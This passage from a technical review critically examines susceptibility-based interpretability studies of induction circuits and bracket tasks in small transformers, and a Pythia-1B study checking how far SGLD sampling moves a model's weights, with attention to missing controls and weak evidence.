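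They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. This is plausible, because zeroing a head's output puts the network in a state that never occurs in training. But the result could also mean that susceptibilities have little to do with a head's function.

For PC2, however, we cannot use the comparison to choose between these readings. In layer 1, PC1 accounts for 99.14 per cent of the variance, so a correlation with the raw susceptibilities is almost entirely a correlation with PC1. Even if the effect of ablation on each token matched its PC2 score perfectly and was uncorrelated with PC1, its correlation with a typical head's susceptibilities would be easy to miss, at only √0.0039, or about 0.06, in layer 1 and about 0.14 in layer 0.

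The choice of heads is also unhelpful, because 0:0 and 1:2 are both multigram heads. Comparing the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 with the other heads in their layer would be more informative. For each token, one could subtract the other heads' average susceptibility from that of the induction heads, do the same with the ablation effects, and correlate the two differences. If the link to the induction circuit is functional, repeated pairs should have low values of the susceptibility difference and high values of the ablation difference.

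The test of direct effects on the logits, which found no consistent relationship in any head, has the same problem with PC1. It is also poorly suited to the first layer, because a previous-token head helps predict a repeated pair by passing information to an induction head and need not raise the right token's logit directly. The test averages over all the coordinates of a head's output, which could hide a strong effect on a small set of tokens. Earlier researchers looked for such effects when they classified individual neurons as predictive or suppressive.

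The signs of the susceptibilities also don't support a literal reading of PC2. Wang and Murfet note that the average raw susceptibilities for induction patterns are positive in every head, including the induction heads, and that the heads differ "in magnitude, not sign".

### Training with PC2 as the guide

A direction might match the circuit's heads and still be a side effect of something else. Wang and Murfet therefore intervened on the training data. They call the approach *patterning*. Let dμ be a desired change in the average excess losses of the heads, and dh a change in how much each token counts in the data. To first order dμ = χ dh, with χ the table of susceptibilities, and the smallest change in the data that produces dμ is

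dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square. If the desired change follows the loadings of PC2, the answer is proportional to the PC2 scores. Induction patterns have negative scores, so promoting the circuit means giving weight to tokens with negative scores.

Each token's training loss was multiplied by a weight that depended on the token's PC2 score. The weight was interpolated linearly between fixed points.

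| Setting | Weight at −2 or below | Weight at −1 | Weight at 0 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repress-0x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Baseline-1x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induce-2x | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Induce-4x | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

Unlike the equation, the rule doesn't change the weights of tokens with positive scores, such as word endings. It also affects far more tokens than the clear cases of induction. If the scores are on the scale of the standardised matrix, their standard deviation is about 0.6, so few tokens score below −2 and most of the affected tokens lie on the slope between −2 and 0. If the scores were also normally distributed, Repress-0x would change the weight of half of all tokens and remove about 12 per cent of the total weight.

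Scoring the training text took about 500 times as much compute as training the network, so Wang and Murfet scored enough text for about 4,000 steps and reused it. Each run lasted about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. They trained four networks for each setting, 16 in all. The Baseline-1x networks saw the same repeated text with ordinary weights, so the repetition cannot explain differences between the settings.

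#### What happened to the circuit

The main outcome was the prefix-matching score, which does not involve susceptibilities. It measures a head's attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form in the Repress-0x networks. They formed earlier and had higher final prefix-matching scores in the networks with extra weight on negative scores. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Baseline networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while Induce-4x networks often had three. The paper presents the results as graphs, without numerical effect sizes or a statistical test.

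The average susceptibilities of induction patterns were about a tenth as large under Repress-0x as at baseline. Under the two Induce settings, they rose sooner but ended only slightly higher. PCA on the first network of each setting gave these results. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Network | PC1 | PC2 | PC2's part of what PC1 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.75% | 2.24% | 53% |
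| Baseline-1x | 94.13% | 2.96% | 50% |
| Repress-0x | 97.07% | 0.98% | 33% |
| Induce-2x | 94.48% | 2.88% | 52% |
| Induce-4x | 95.84% | 2.16% | 52% |

PC2 shrinks when the circuit fails to form, as the label implies. But it is no larger in the Induce-4x network than at baseline, although that setting produces stronger induction heads and often more of them. The size of PC2 may therefore indicate that the circuit is present, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength. PC2 also doesn't vanish under Repress-0x. The remainder could be the contrast between the two layers, which makes up much of PC2 in the joint matrix.

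The intervention also changed the average susceptibilities of word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets in the Repress-0x network. On the original data, Baseline-1x had the lowest loss and Repress-0x the highest, so the additional induction heads did not make the Induce networks better overall. These comparisons use one network per setting.

The experiment is good evidence that tokens with negative PC2 scores matter for the formation of the circuit. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind the weighting. The equation predicts a shift in each head's average excess loss near a trained checkpoint, but Wang and Murfet do not report that quantity for the retrained networks. They also changed the data from the first step of training, which is far outside the range where a first-order prediction must hold.

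#### Whether plain pattern matching would do the same

One could also search the text for repeated pairs and weight those directly, and there is strong reason to expect a similar result. If repeated pairs contribute nothing to the loss, training no longer rewards the network for predicting them, and if they count four times as much, training rewards copying more. We would expect this whether or not susceptibilities were used to choose the weights.

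Wang and Murfet do not include that comparison, which would show whether PC2 adds anything to a simple rule. They also do not test giving the same weights to random tokens, or weighting tokens by another principal component. These two controls would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the training loss at all, although random weights seem unlikely to make the circuit form earlier in one setting and prevent it from forming in another.

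A simple rule might fall short because a single pattern in the data can appear in many forms, and filtering out the obvious cases may leave the rest. The formal definition of an induction pattern, for example, requires an exact match and ignores repetitions that end in "the" or "to". The tokens that PC2 picks out might include repetitions that this definition misses. They might also include tokens that repeat nothing, such as tokens that merely come late in a text.

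The two methods are best compared on tokens where they disagree. One group of networks could train with extra weight only on tokens that have strongly negative PC2 scores but don't meet the written definition, and another with extra weight only on tokens that meet the definition but have PC2 scores near zero. If only the first group formed induction heads early, PC2 would be better than the definition at identifying the tokens that help the circuit form.

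#### A bracket task in which the rule was unknown

A second experiment in the same paper suggests where susceptibilities could be more useful than a rule. Wang and Murfet studied small transformers that judge whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training set leaves out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A network can therefore score perfectly on the training set either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts, and testing it on the omitted sequences shows which method it learned.

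Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training sequences affected the local learning coefficient of networks of each type. The sequences that raised it most for nesting networks, compared with counting networks, were correct sequences followed by two extra closing parentheses. They wrote a program to generate more of these and trained 100 networks on the enriched data. All 100 learned to count, and mean accuracy on the omitted sequences fell from 0.310 with the original data to 0.004.

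Here the susceptibilities helped researchers find a previously unknown rule, and the rule was then enough on its own. Researchers already knew the rule for induction, so that experiment could not show that susceptibilities help find unknown rules.

The bracket task also shows that an intervention can produce the predicted outcome for a different reason than the one predicted, so such an outcome only partly supports the explanation behind the experiment. Wang and Murfet designed a second dataset to raise the learning coefficient of counting networks. Instead, the coefficient fell for both counting and nesting networks, and it fell more for nesting networks. Training should favour solutions with lower coefficients, so nesting still gained, and mean accuracy rose to 0.497.

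#### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet did not use susceptibilities to choose the changes in their experiments on UMAP fins. To stunt the spacing fin, they replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and each run of spaces leading to newlines with a single newline. The tokens that had formed the fin then spread out near the tail of the map. The network's loss was slightly worse on the original text but nearly unchanged on the edited text, so the damage was mostly limited to runs of spaces.

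To create a fin, one experiment gave each closing curly bracket a 50 per cent chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 brackets, with all lengths equally likely. A new fin appeared at the head of the map, with its tokens ordered roughly by the number of brackets before them.

This is more impressive than removing a fin, but it lacks a control. Wang and Murfet mapped the new network on the edited text and the original network on the original text. Tokens deep in a run of brackets have almost identical contexts, so they might form a sheet in any network that uses context. Mapping the original network on the edited text would show whether the fin depends on training.

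In a run of random length, the chance of another bracket is about 98 per cent after 5 brackets and 96 per cent after 25, so treating those positions differently would barely improve a network's predictions. If the fin separates them clearly, the order of its tokens is unlikely to come from predictability or from a count that the network learned because it was useful. Attention to the share of brackets in the recent text could produce that order instead. Each fin experiment appears to use only one retrained network.

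### How far the sampler moves the weights

All these results depend on random samples of the weights that stay close to the trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked this for Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples contained almost no information about the loss.

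To avoid this, they drew weights only from a region where the model's predictions on the test task, closing nested brackets, changed only slightly and no group of weights moved by more than half its typical size. They first identified a bracket circuit of 26 components using interventions alone, so they had an independent account of the mechanism. They then compared the shape of the loss with the effect of removing components, for all 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 public checkpoints.

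Their main measure of shape was the Fisher trace, which sums the sensitivity of the model's predictions to each of a component's weights. They tested whether the trace changed between neighbouring checkpoints when the effect of ablation did, controlling for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step.

| Comparison of changes | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| A component's Fisher trace and its own ablation effect | 0.51 |
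| Its Fisher trace and the median ablation effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Its Fisher trace and the ablation effect of a random other component | 0.26 |

The trend of the whole model predicts a component's Fisher trace almost as well as the component's own ablation effect does, so the first correlation is limited evidence of a link between a component's geometry and its function. Some of the signal is specific to the component, since its own effect did better than such substitutes for 82 per cent of components. A different measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's own ablation effect and only 0.12 with the median. The high correlation is partly expected, because slightly scaling the output is close to a small ablation.

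Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task. On natural text with brackets, the final-checkpoint agreement between a related geometric estimate and ablation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

#### What carries over to susceptibilities

Ji and colleagues estimated learning coefficients, not per-token susceptibilities, so their correlations do not apply directly to PC1 or PC2. The warning about the sampler still applies, because susceptibilities use the same kind of draws. In the 3-million-parameter network, the tether lets a typical weight move by about 0.06. The susceptibility papers do not compare this with the size of the weights. Weights of about 0.06 would keep a head's output on the same scale as its 256-number input, so a typical draw may well move a weight by as much as its own size. That would be less than in Pythia-1B but more than the limit Ji and colleagues imposed.

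Large movements change what a susceptibility measures. If the draws stay very close to the trained weights and spread equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, a simple expansion, which is not in the papers, gives

χ ≈ −σ² g·g_xy − ½ σ⁴ tr(M M_xy).

Here g and M are the slope and curvature of the average loss with respect to the head's weights, and g_xy and M_xy are the corresponding quantities for the token's loss relative to the average. The formula leaves out the sampler's bias toward low loss and the term that all heads share. At an exact minimum g is zero, so only curvature matters. A head then has a negative susceptibility for a token when weight changes that raise the average loss raise that token's loss even more. For larger weight changes, further terms matter, and the covariance increasingly describes how a damaged head behaves.

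Researchers could distinguish the two cases by replacing the losses with their quadratic approximations on the same draws, as Ji and colleagues did for the learning coefficient. If PC2 still separated the induction circuit from the other heads, the separation would reflect the network's structure near its trained weights. If the separation disappeared, PC2 would depend on what happens when the sampler takes a head far from its normal working state.

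The shared trend in Pythia-1B is also a reason to be cautious about evidence from timing. PC2 grows while the induction circuit forms, but many quantities change together during training. A useful control would compare PC2's growth with the development of every head, not just the induction heads. A match with the induction heads would be weak evidence if the median head matched almost as closely.
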